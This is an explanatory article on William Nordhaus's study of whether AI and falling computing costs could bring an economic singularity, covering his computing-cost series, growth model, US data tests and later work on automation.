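# William Nordhaus's tests for an AI-driven economic singularity

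## Nordhaus, the falling cost of computing and the question he asked

William Nordhaus (1941–2026) was a Yale economist who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for bringing climate change into the analysis of long-run growth. Late in his career he examined the claim that computers and artificial intelligence (AI) would improve until they could replace human labor, and that economic growth would then speed up without limit. At the time, this claim was more common among computer scientists than economists. For practical purposes, he dated such an economic singularity to when growth passes 20% a year. He built a growth model in which a singularity can happen, worked out which signs should come before it, and looked for them in US statistics. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

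The paper exists in three versions. Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) came out that September as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organization. A revised draft with the same title (Nordhaus 2017) is dated January 2, 2017, and the final text (Nordhaus 2021) appeared in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. The data and code Nordhaus deposited with the final article include a file on computer performance last changed in June 2014 and a growth model whose file name is dated the same month. He had therefore framed the question about eight years before ChatGPT made it popular. He presented the first version as "not a tract for or against Singularity". In the opening pages of the final version, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, he calls the conclusion tentative and offers the tests as a source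 of early warning.

### An economist who measured growth

Nordhaus began by studying technology in his doctoral thesis at MIT, *A Theory of Endogenous Technological Change* (1967), which addressed a gap in the work of his supervisor, Robert Solow. Solow had traced most of the rise in output per worker to better technology, but his model treated technology as coming from outside the economy. Nordhaus asked what produces it inside the economy, hence the word "endogenous" in the title.

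Nordhaus taught at Yale from 1967 and spent much of his time there on how to measure growth. In 1972 he and James Tobin proposed a measure of economic welfare to correct for what national output leaves out. In a 1996 study of lighting, he priced the light itself instead of the lamps and candles, and argued that official price indexes miss much of the gain when a new device does an old job better. He was also critical of theorists who neglected measurement. Decker (2026), in *Bill Nordhaus (1941-2026)*, recalls that Nordhaus, in a 1973 review, criticized Jay Forrester for never testing *World Dynamics*, a computer model of economic collapse, against data.

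His best-known work compares the damage from climate change with the cost of preventing it. The resulting model has underpinned dozens of regulations on fossil fuels, according to the New York Times obituary that MIT News summarized in *William Nordhaus Dies; Nobel Winner Influenced Climate Policy* (2026). He shared the Nobel prize with Paul Romer, who studied how economies generate new ideas, a subject close to that of Nordhaus's thesis. Nordhaus died on October 30, 2026, aged 85.

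### Two centuries of computing on one scale

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus treated computers as he had treated lamps. To compare a clerk with a pencil, a mechanical adding machine and a modern PC, he measured how fast and at what cost each completes a standard task, regardless of what it is made of. His unit of computing power is a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two such numbers in 80 seconds.

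No single task suits all 253 devices in the study, so Nordhaus linked several measures end to end. For the oldest machines he used the speed of addition. In a test that Burroughs reported in 1909, its calculator was about six times as fast as a trained clerk. For machines from the Second World War to about 1975 he used a formula that combines memory, word length and speed. For later ones he used benchmark suites, which time a computer on jobs such as compressing files or playing chess. The cost is mainly the yearly cost of owning the machine, at 10% interest and 10% depreciation, spread over 2,000 hours of use.

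A chained index like this could accumulate errors over a gain of many billions, so Nordhaus checked it against a direct comparison. His colleague Ray Fair had an ordinary Dell computer perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. Compared directly with a person, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful, which is close to the chained index's estimate of 410 billion. This check tests the index only on arithmetic.

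From manual calculation to 2006, computing improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the measure. The cost of a fixed amount of computing power fell from about $500 to about $6 × 10⁻¹¹ in 2006 prices. Almost all of the improvement came after a sharp break around 1945. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s had perhaps ten times the capability of a skilled clerk. Nordhaus considered his data from before 1945 crude, and he noted that none of the modern benchmarks weights its tasks by economic importance.

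AI forecasters used the series because cheap hardware may be one condition for machines that match the brain. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used a 2001 draft in which performance grew 55% a year from 1940, or tenfold about every five years. Two other long series gave a tenfold gain every 5 and every 5.6 years. One of them draws largely on the same data as Nordhaus, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had collected, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The pace has also varied. In a companion page on recent prices, AI Impacts found that the cheapest hardware improved only tenfold every 10 to 16 years between 2011 and 2017, and warned that this slower pace could make forecasts of affordable AI hardware wrong.

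The pace has since picked up, at least for the chips that AI companies buy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys rose about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Nearly all the gain came after mid-2024, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. At 49% a year, performance per dollar grows tenfold in a little under six years, which is close to the average rate since 1940. The two rates are not fully comparable, because Epoch AI uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, while Nordhaus mostly used performance on tasks.

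### What "53% a year" means

The singularity paper updates the computing series. Its headline figure, in the 2015 version, is that the cost of a standard computation declined by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012. The two later versions keep the figure and move the end date to 2014. The figure cannot be right as stated. If a cost falls 53% a year, each dollar becomes 47 cents after one year, and after 72 years the cost has fallen by about 24 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the whole vertical axis of Nordhaus's accompanying chart covers only 16.

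There are two other ways to read the number.

| Reading of "53% a year" | Cost after one year, from $1 | Total fall, 1940–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| The cost falls 53% | $0.47 | about 24 orders of magnitude |
| The cost falls at a logarithmic rate of 0.53 | $0.59 | about 17 orders of magnitude |
| Computing per dollar grows 53% | $0.65 | about 13 orders of magnitude |

The logarithmic reading is worth considering because Nordhaus used logarithmic rates throughout the 2007 study, where he put the improvement since 1945 at 45% a year, or about 57% in ordinary terms. But a logarithmic rate of 0.53 is still too high to match the chart, and it is well above the rate in his earlier data. The median device of the 1940s cost about $26 for a given amount of computing power, and the median device of 2000–2006 cost about $1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is a fall of eleven orders of magnitude in just under 60 years,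 or growth in computing per dollar of roughly 55% a year. An early draft, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), also counts against the logarithmic reading. It expressed a gain of one to five trillion times over a century as 30% to 35% a year, which is correct only as ordinary growth in performance.

So the 53% is almost certainly the annual growth in the computing that a dollar buys, which means the cost itself fell about 35% a year. Reading 53% as the annual fall in cost would overstate 72 years of progress by a factor of more than ten billion, but none of the tests in the singularity paper depends on the number.

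### Explosion or stagnation

In 1965, the mathematician Irving John Good gave the best-known account of what might follow from such a trend. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

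The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned this into a forecast. His chart *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* plots the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, which is roughly the inverse of Nordhaus's series. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil extended such curves to predict a singularity in 2045. He offered less on the economy. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, quotes him as writing that output could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year, and finds little support for this in US growth between 2002 and 2024.

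A standard milestone in this literature is the point at which computers match the raw capacity of the brain, estimated at 10¹⁸ operations a second. Nordhaus expected them to reach it by 2017. But by his own figures, the fastest supercomputer of 2016 performed 93 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and speeds were growing 82% a year, which puts the milestone at about 2020. The 2017 date seems to be left over from the 2015 version of the paper, which gave a higher speed for the fastest machine. Nordhaus did not think that speed translates easily into intelligence.

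Economists had mostly worried that growth would slow or stop. Thomas Malthus expected population to outrun food, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) predicted that resources would run out. More recently, Robert Gordon has argued that the great inventions are behind us, and Lawrence Summers argued that demand would stay weak for a long time after 2008. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, yet he expected no great acceleration in productivity. Nordhaus doubted that both could be true.

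Nordhaus's own objection to the forecasters was that they left out economics. Progress in computing need not raise growth as a whole, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". People cannot eat what their iPhones produce, and making almost anything takes labor, energy and materials as well as information. In 2007 he had made the related point that, to a first approximation, better computers add to welfare in proportion to their share of all capital. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. The same rate of improvement was therefore worth some twenty times as much to the economy in 2000 as in 1945, though computing was still a small part of the whole. Whether a singularity is coming then depends on whether that part keeps growing until it dominates, which economic statistics can help show.

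### If superintelligence came

Nordhaus mostly treats the singularity as a matter of growth rates and wages, but near the end of the paper he briefly discusses it as a danger. He observed that bows and arrows, machine guns and nuclear weapons all gave their first owners only a temporary advantage, because even closely held secrets spread. Whoever builds superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field) should therefore expect military, commercial and political rivals to have it soon afterwards. He also listed the superintelligent machines themselves as adversaries.

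Nordhaus thought it "super-naïve" to rely on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. A single unethical designer could leave the laws out, he argued, and an arms race would probably follow. He ended the passage with John von Neumann's 1955 warning that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs" in technology. In his concluding comments he remarked, half in jest, that people would still have at least one job, working out how to protect people from machines.

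Nordhaus gave this only a few paragraphs, without a model or data, and relied on the comparison with weapons. That comparison may fail in the case that interested Good, where the first ultraintelligent machine can design its own successors. Its owner's lead could then widen instead of fading, and Nordhaus did not discuss that possibility. Still, the passage shows that "not near" was a judgment about timing, and that he did not expect a singularity, if it came, to be purely beneficial.

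### The terms of the argument

Nordhaus's case depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one thing with another when relative prices change. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two quantities, divided by the percentage change in the ratio of their prices, with the sign reversed. Suppose a firm spends $100 on computing and $100 on clerks, and the price of computing halves. With an elasticity of one, the firm uses twice as much computing per clerk and still spends equal amounts on each. With an elasticity of two, it uses four times as much and spends two dollars on computing for every dollar on clerks. With an elasticity of one half, it uses about 1.4 times as much and spends about 70 cents on computing for every dollar on clerks. The thing that gets cheaper therefore takes a growing share of spending when the elasticity is above one, and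 a shrinking share when it is below one, even though people use more of it.

Nordhaus gave an example with realistic numbers. Computers made up about 2.0% of spending in 2000, and their price fell about 10% a year relative to other goods. With an elasticity of 1.25, their share would grow by 2.5% a year (a quarter of 10%) and reach 2.6% after a decade, almost exactly as happened. With an elasticity of 0.75, it would fall to about 1.6%.

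The capital share is the part of national income that does not go to labor. If a taxi company takes in $100 after paying for fuel and repairs, and pays its drivers $65 in wages and benefits, its capital share is 35%. With driverless cars and no other staff, it would be 100%. In national statistics, the capital share includes depreciation, royalties on minerals and the earnings of the self-employed, though part of those earnings is pay for work.

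Information capital means the computers, communication equipment, software and similar assets that firms use in production. Total factor productivity rises when output grows by more than the growth in labor and capital explains. A bakery that bakes 3% more bread with the same bakers and ovens has raised its total factor productivity by 3%. The capital-output ratio is the stock of capital divided by a year's output, with both corrected for price changes. An economy with $3 trillion of buildings, machines and software and $1 trillion of yearly output has a ratio of three. The price correction matters a lot for computers, because a firm that replaces a $1,000 machine with a faster one at the same price has added to its capital without spending more.

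## The growth model: how substitution could make growth accelerate

Fast progress in computing could raise growth across the whole economy in two ways. Consumers could spend more of their income on the goods that improve fastest, or firms could replace labor with information capital. Nordhaus models these separately, and only replacing labor with capital can lead to a singularity.

### Demand: spending that moves toward the fastest sector

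The demand model has two sectors, information and handicrafts. Both use the same input, such as labor, and productivity in each sector rises at a constant rate. If productivity rises 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, information becomes about 10% cheaper each year relative to handicrafts. Leaving aside any growth in the input, total consumption grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by each sector's share of spending. In this example, it grows 5% a year when people spend equal amounts on both.

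These shares change as prices change. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts grows at a yearly rate of (σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two goods and h₁ and h₂ are their rates of productivity growth. With an elasticity of 0.75, the ratio falls 2.5% a year. After 50 years, information accounts for 22% of spending, and consumption grows 2.2% a year. This is the familiar form of the Baumol effect, "cost disease", in which the sector that hardly improves takes a growing share of spending. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio rises 2.5% a year. After 50 years, information accounts for 78% of spending, and consumption grows 7.8% a year. Nordhaus calls this case "Baumol's cost euphoria".

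Unlike the 2015 version, the 2017 draft points out that even extreme euphoria is not a singularity. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest component, so growth in this example can approach 10% a year but never pass it. The approach would also be slow. Computers received 2% of spending in 2000, and with an elasticity of 1.25, their share would take about 155 years to reach one half. Over the first decade, the shift would add 0.06 percentage points to yearly growth.

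The ceiling exists because consumers use up what they buy, so nothing the information sector makes adds to the input both sectors use. Once firms can invest their output, it can add to that input.

### Supply: capital that replaces labor

The supply model has a single product, which people can either consume or turn into new capital. Labor and information capital produce it:

Y = F(AK, L)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, and A is the productivity of each unit of capital, which improves at a constant rate h. The product AK is effective capital, which doubles if there are twice as many computers or if each computer is twice as good. For simplicity, Nordhaus counts every input other than information capital as labor, which grows at a slow rate n. People save a fixed fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year. Capital therefore grows by sY − δK a year,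 a growth rate of sY/K − δ.

Output growth is again a weighted average, this time of the growth in effective capital and the growth in labor:

growth of output = α(h + sY/K − δ) + (1 − α)n

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises 1%. In a competitive economy, it equals capital's share of income. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor determines how α changes as effective capital becomes abundant.

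| Elasticity | Capital share in the long run | Growth of output in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below one | Falls to zero | n, so no growth per worker |
| Exactly one | Constant | n + αh/(1 − α), a constant rate |
| Above one | Rises to 100% | h + sY/K − δ, which keeps rising |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below one, labor limits how much output can grow. With an elasticity of one half and an initial capital share of 35%, even infinite effective capital would raise output per worker by only 54%. If the elasticity is exactly one, output and capital eventually grow at the same rate. With a capital share of 35%, constant labor and technology that improves 10% a year, that rate is 5.4% a year, which is fast by historical standards but does not accelerate.

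When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one, labor contributes a shrinking share of output, and output approaches cAK, where c is a constant. Dividing by K gives Y/K = cA, so output per unit of capital grows at h, the rate at which technology improves. In the formula for growth, h and δ stay fixed while sY/K rises, so growth accelerates. If h is 10%, sY/K doubles about every seven years. Better machines produce more output, and savings from that output buy more machines, which by then have improved again.

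Growth keeps accelerating only if technology keeps improving. If A stayed constant, Y/K would level off, and so would growth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that investment alone can sustain growth if capital replaces labor easily enough, but the required elasticity of substitution may be well above one. In Nordhaus's model, any elasticity above one is enough, because a growing A eventually outweighs any rate of depreciation.

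Nordhaus found the result so surprising that he ran a simulation to make sure it was not a mistake. He assumed constant labor, technology that improves 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, at about the time the capital share passes 80%. By about year 70, it exceeds 200% a year, the top of his chart.

The timing depends on how much people save and how fast capital wears out. Suppose they save 20% of output, capital wears out at 5% a year, the capital stock starts at three times yearly output, and the capital share starts at 35%. Growth then begins at about 4% a year and passes 20% after roughly 50 years, when the capital share is about 75%.

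### Wages soar while labor's share shrinks

In the same model, effective capital per worker has to grow a great deal before capital dominates. When the elasticity is constant, the ratio of capital's share to labor's share is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. At an elasticity of 1.25, this power is one fifth. Raising the capital share from 35% to 80% increases the ratio from 0.54 to 4, a factor of about 7.4, so effective capital per worker must increase by 7.4 to the fifth power, or roughly 22,600 times. If better technology alone raised it by 10% a year, this would take about 105 years, though investment would shorten the wait.

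| | At the start | When the capital share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Effective capital per worker | 1 | about 22,600 |
| Output per worker | 1 | about 363 |
| Wage | 1 | about 112 |
| Labor's share of income | 65% | 20% |

In this example, workers' share of income falls by more than two thirds, but they become over a hundred times richer. Each worker has vastly more effective capital to work with, which makes an extra hour of labor more valuable even though capital could do most of the work. With constant labor, wages always grow 1/σ times as fast as output, or four fifths as fast at an elasticity of 1.25, so workers gain less from a given rise in output when labor is easier to replace. In the simulation, wages are growing 200% a year by year 80.

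This happy result assumes that all workers are alike. Nordhaus also considers an economy in which information capital can replace unskilled workers perfectly but skilled workers only imperfectly. Unskilled wages then fall in step with the price of capital, while skilled wages soar. He compares unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and whom employers prized until adding machines arrived. If computers instead replaced doctors, teachers and central bankers, skilled workers would move into unskilled jobs and wages would become more equal.

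In either case, almost all income eventually goes to the owners of capital, an outcome Nordhaus calls "the euthanasia of the laboring classes". Average income would still soar, because people own companies, directly or through governments and other institutions. The distribution of income would depend on politics, taxes and inheritance, which he leaves out of the model.

### Two claims that do not fit the equations

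In Nordhaus's model, the return on capital and real interest rates rise as growth accelerates, although his 2017 draft says they fall to zero. The owner of a unit of capital earns αY/K a year and loses δ to wear. As the economy approaches the singularity, α tends to one and Y/K grows without limit, so the return also grows without limit. In the example with a 20% saving rate, the return rises from about 7% a year to more than 75% after 50 years.

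The claim echoes John Maynard Keynes, who expected capital to become so plentiful that it would earn almost nothing. As Nordhaus explains, Keynes was describing an economy with an elasticity below one, in which both the return on capital and its share of income fall to zero. When the elasticity is above one, the return on each unit of effective capital still falls. At an elasticity of 1.25 and a starting capital share of 35%, it falls by about 98% and then levels off. But each dollar invested buys ever more effective capital, which more than makes up for the fall.

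Nordhaus also expects effective capital to rise "increasingly rapidly relative to output", and he makes an accelerating capital-output ratio one of his tests. But if output approaches cAK, the ratio AK/Y approaches a ceiling of 1/c. In the worked example, the ratio is 62 times its starting level when the capital share reaches 80%, and it can never exceed 190 times that level. With a 20% saving rate, it rises 7% to 8% a year for the first four decades, then slows just as output growth starts to rise sharply. A rapid rise in the ratio could still be an early sign of a singularity, but the model doesn't produce the acceleration he looks for, and the ratio would hardly change close to the singularity.

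### Growth that rises forever and output that becomes infinite

Economists distinguish two kinds of growth explosion, which Trammell and Korinek call Type I and Type II in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, following earlier work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite on every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a specific date. For example, if output doubles in ten years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, output becomes infinite after 20 years.

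*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that Nordhaus did not make this distinction. His equations show that his main model is Type I, because its growth rate keeps doubling but never becomes infinite. In the demand model, growth rises and then levels off, so there is no explosion. *Nonlinear Domar aggregation over transforming production networks* (2024) describes his singularity as extreme exponential growth, but this understates it, since exponential growth has a constant rate.

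Nordhaus mentioned a possible Type II explosion in passing. In some models of research, new knowledge raises output, and the extra output funds more research. If doubling the resources for research more than doubles the yearly gain in knowledge, output becomes infinite in finite time. He set these models aside because measured productivity growth had not accelerated, and because they leave out the likelihood that ideas become harder to find.

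Infinite output is physically impossible, as Growiec and Prettner note, but growth could still speed up greatly before it reached a limit. In their account, growth after full automation rises toward the rate at which computing hardware accumulates, historically 20% to 30% a year. Growth would then pass Nordhaus's threshold without accelerating forever. Nordhaus thought resource limits might recede as fast as production grew, and he pointed out that the energy needed for a computation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. This is good evidence for computing, but transport and heating have far less room to save energy.

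### Tasks that machines have yet to learn

The function F in Nordhaus's model never changes, so an economy with an elasticity below one can never have a singularity. Models of automation instead divide production into tasks and let machines take them over one at a time. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones assume that tasks are complements, so the weakest ones limit output and growth depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Automating another task raises the capital share. But as capital accumulates, the automated tasks become cheap and take less of total spending, which lowers the capital share. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the two effects can balance. In one of their examples, the economy grows steadily and labor keeps about two thirds of income, even as the share of tasks that people perform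 shrinks toward zero.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo gave another reason why automation need not lead to a singularity. In their model, innovators keep creating complex new tasks that people do better than machines. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, growth and the capital share stay stable. Nordhaus replied that superintelligent machines would take over the work of automating tasks and do it faster than innovators could create new ones. He admitted that this reply was highly speculative, and it goes beyond his own model, where technology improves at the same rate no matter how capable machines become. The reply also holds only if such machines learn the new tasks quickly, which is the point in dispute.

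More recently, *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which the pace of automation depends on what is produced. Each task generates data as people or machines perform it, and the data make capital better at that task. Firms use capital or labor for each task, whichever is cheaper. With a fixed stock of capital, automation eventually becomes very slow, and people keep a long tail of tasks. But when households can invest, more output brings more capital and more data, and each makes the other more useful. This leads to a Type II explosion, even if tasks are strong complements and extra data bring steeply diminishing returns.

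Farboodi and colleagues say their model differs from Nordhaus's in two ways. Nordhaus assumes that technology improves at a fixed exponential rate, while in their model the improvement comes from production itself. He also needs an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one. In their model, the two can be complements at any given level of automation, because the set of automated tasks keeps growing until capital can do nearly everything. They also cite a 2025 paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which a model of research reaches a singularity if new ideas improve capital enough.

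Farboodi and colleagues also forecast a much worse outcome for workers than Nordhaus does. In his model, wages soar because capital never replaces labor completely and each worker becomes more productive. In theirs, wages stagnate in the long run despite explosive growth, because machines keep taking over the tasks in which labor was still scarce. If they are right about how automation spreads, an elasticity below one in today's data would not rule out a singularity later. But their result depends on data never losing their value and on machines being able to learn every task from data.

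## The tests on US data and the estimate of a century

If information capital were beginning to replace labor as the model describes, several economic statistics should already be changing. Nordhaus looked for these changes in US data, and he revised his list of tests between drafts.

| Test | 2015 draft | 2017 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending shifts toward fast-improving goods | Negative | Negative, but left out of the count |
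| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one | Not included | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Negative | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Positive |
| Prices of capital goods fall ever faster | Negative | Dropped |
| Capital-output ratio rises ever faster | Negative | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive | Positive |
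| Wage growth accelerates | Negative | Dropped |
| Mismeasurement hides fast productivity growth | Discussed, not counted | Negative |

In the 2015 draft, five tests are negative and two are positive. In the 2017 draft, three are negative, two are positive and one is ambiguous. The figures for consumption, capital and wages are the same in both drafts, but only the 2017 draft includes the elasticity estimates and the productivity figures for individual industries. The files Nordhaus deposited with the 2021 article suggest that he updated little except the productivity data. He last changed the consumption and capital spreadsheets in June 2014, and the productivity spreadsheets in August and September 2019.

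*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, reports that four of the six supply-side predictions in the 2015 draft failed because the estimates had the opposite sign. Only the capital-output ratio itself moved in the opposite direction, falling instead of rising. Productivity and wages kept growing and capital goods kept getting cheaper, but none of these trends was speeding up.

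### What consumers buy

The demand test is whether people spend a larger share of their money on goods that become cheaper. Nordhaus used official US data on 89 categories of consumption, from owner-occupied housing to food eaten on farms. For each period, he compared the change in a category's share of spending with the change in its relative price.

Between 1929 and 2012, a good whose relative price fell 10% typically lost about 4.4% of its share, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.56. When Nordhaus pooled the shorter periods, the implied elasticity was about 0.81. Both results are statistically significant and point to Baumol's cost disease. But the regression for the whole period covers only 48 categories, presumably those with data back to 1929, so it leaves out goods invented since, including computers. The regression for 1990–2013 covers 90 categories and implies an elasticity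 of about 1.17, though the difference from one is not statistically significant.

He also looked at six categories of information technology. As a group, they became cheaper and gained share in every period. But three of the six lost share between 1990 and 2012, including video equipment, even though its relative price fell 11% a year. Internet access gained share fastest, at about 25% a year, but hardly anyone could buy it in 1990, so this growth is weak evidence of how people respond to prices.

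The effect on overall growth was tiny either way. In the 2015 draft, Nordhaus calculated it for a group of well-measured categories that make up about a third of the economy. Changing shares took about 0.1 percentage points a year off consumption growth, and most of that came from gasoline. Without gasoline, the loss was 0.015 points.

### How easily capital replaces labor

Nordhaus estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor by comparing capital per hour of work with capital's share of income. If technology improves capital and labor equally, a rise in capital per hour increases capital's share when the elasticity is above one and reduces it when the elasticity is below one.

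Technology may also favor one of the two, and a steady bias of this kind could move the shares by itself, so Nordhaus ran the estimates with and without a time trend to absorb it. He also ran each version with a correction for errors that persist from one year to the next.

| Period | No bias | No bias, corrected | Steady bias | Steady bias, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
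| 1948–1965 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Every estimate that allows for a bias is below one. For the full period, neither corrected estimate differs significantly from one, so Nordhaus called the test ambiguous.

Neither version fits his growth model well. In the model, technology improves only capital, but the estimates without a bias assume that it improves labor just as much. The estimates with a bias drop that assumption, but they imply that technology improved labor more than capital. With an elasticity of 0.66, the long rise in capital per worker would otherwise have lowered capital's share, which was higher in 2014 than in 1948.

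The earlier studies he reviewed disagree too. In 1961 Kenneth Arrow and colleagues found elasticities mostly below one, while in 1976 Ernst Berndt found values around 1.2. Robert Chirinko's 2008 survey put the weight of the evidence below one. In 2014 Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated about 1.25, the value in Nordhaus's simulation, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found 0.7 for US manufacturing. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes the question as still open. It adds that the elasticity may not be a stable feature of the economy, because warehouses, trucks and software may be too different to add up into a single quantity of capital.

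Even when the elasticity is above one, its exact value affects how long the change takes. At 1.12, the highest estimate for the full period, better technology alone would take about 196 years to raise capital's share from 35% to 80%, compared with 105 years in the earlier example, which used 1.25.

Nordhaus also estimated an elasticity for information capital by comparing its share of all capital with its relative price. For information-processing equipment, he found 1.57 over 1929–2015 but only 0.71 after 2000. For software, the figure after 2000 was 1.25. This method attributes every change in share to prices, so it can be very inaccurate when prices hardly move. For research and development in the 1990s, it gives an elasticity of 387. The method also measures how information capital replaces other capital, such as buildings and trucks, although a singularity depends on how it replaces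 people.

### Productivity, wages and the stock of capital

Faster productivity growth is the most direct prediction of the singularity hypothesis, though Nordhaus noted that it could have other causes. He looked at US total factor productivity by decade since 1890. Its growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970. It averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014.

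Wages should accelerate along with output. In the 2015 draft, Nordhaus measured hourly pay including benefits and adjusted it for the price of what workers produce, which gives the wage that matters to an employer. He also tested whether capital goods were getting cheaper relative to wages at an increasing rate. Wage growth and the relative decline in capital prices both slowed after 2000.

| Average change per year | 1960–1990 | 1990–2000 | After 2000 |
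|---|---|---|---|
| Real pay, whole economy | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Real pay, private business | 2.3% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Price of capital relative to wages | −1.4% | −1.5% | −0.5% |
| Capital-output ratio, all private capital | −0.5% | −1.2% | −0.2% |
| Capital-output ratio, information-processing equipment | 6.4% | 5.5% | 3.9% |

*The last period ends in 2013 for pay and in 2012 for the other rows.*

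The result for the capital-output ratio is less clear than the "negative" in his summary suggests. For all private capital, the ratio fell. But capital in the growth model means information capital only, and information-processing equipment grew much faster than output. The ratio of this equipment to output rose by 4% to 6% a year, not far below the 7% to 8% in the early decades of the worked example with a 20% saving rate. The evidence against a singularity is that this rise was slowing. For computers alone, it slowed from 21% a year in the 1990s to 6% a year after 2000.

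### The two positive tests

Capital's share of income was roughly flat for decades and then rose. Nordhaus estimated that from 2000 it rose 0.47 percentage points a year in the whole economy and 0.42 points a year in nonfarm business. By 2015 it was about 40%. When he assumed the trend changed in 1990 instead, the estimated rise was only about 0.2 points a year.

He warned that these figures are probably too high. Some economists, including Matthew Rognlie, attributed much of the rise to housing, which counts as capital but does not replace workers. This objection is weaker for nonfarm business, which excludes owner-occupied homes and still shows almost the same trend. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* notes that Rognlie's caution also covers markups, the margins firms charge above their costs. A firm that raises its margins shifts income from workers to owners without buying any machines,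 so capital's share of income would no longer measure capital's contribution to output, which is the quantity in the model.

Nordhaus also made a small check on the military, where he saw strong incentives to replace people with machines. The share of US defense spending that went to pay had risen slightly over two decades, whereas the singularity model predicts that it would fall.

The other positive test is information capital's share of all private capital.

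| Share of private capital | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| Intellectual property products | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| Total | 4.6% | 9.1% | 10.1% |

Most of the increase came before 1990. Since then, equipment's share has fallen, which Nordhaus found surprising, and intellectual property's share has risen. More than half of the intellectual property in 2012 was research and development, such as drug research, and only a quarter was software. Computers and software alone rose from 1.4% of private capital in 1990 to 2.1% in 2012.

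In the 2015 draft, Nordhaus called these two tests perhaps the most useful of the set. Both compare sums of money in the same year, so errors in price indexes hardly affect them. They are also the two tests that came out positive, and his conclusion depends on how slowly both shares were rising.

### From two trends to a century

To turn these trends into a date, Nordhaus estimated when the capital share would reach about 80%, the level that matched his chosen threshold of 20% growth in his simulation. That level depends on the simulation's settings. With constant labor, output grows 20% a year at a capital share of 80% only if effective capital grows 25% a year, with 10 points from better technology and 15 from investment. If technology improved more slowly, investment would have to contribute more, or the capital share would have to be higher.

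He then extended capital's share in a straight line. At 0.47 percentage points a year, the share would take 85 years to rise from 40% to 80%, which it would reach in 2100. He added a margin of 20 years either way, depending on the years in the regression. That margin does not cover his own slower trend of 0.2 points a year, which would take about 200 years. His summary table rounds the wait up to 100 years.

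For information capital, he assumed a constant percentage growth rate instead of linear growth. A rise from 4.6% to 10.1% in 52 years is about 1.5% a year, and at that rate the share reaches 80% after roughly 140 years, around 2150. He reported only that it would take more than 100 years. Both projections depend heavily on the choice of method.

| Time to reach 80% | Straight line | Constant percentage growth |
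|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income, from 2015 | 85 years (his method) | about 60 years |
| Information capital's share of capital, from 2012 | about 660 years | about 140 years (his method) |

The estimate also depends on the period chosen. If information capital's share kept growing at its 1990–2012 rate, it would take more than 400 years to reach 80%.

The model uses the share of all income that goes to information capital, but neither projection uses that share. The first projection counts every kind of capital, so it starts from 40%. If all capital earned the same return, information capital would have received about 4% of income. The true figure is probably higher, because computers and software wear out quickly and must earn back their cost sooner. The second projection counts information capital but measures it as a share of all capital instead of income. If information capital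 made up 80% of all capital and all capital received 40% of income, information capital would receive about 32% of income.

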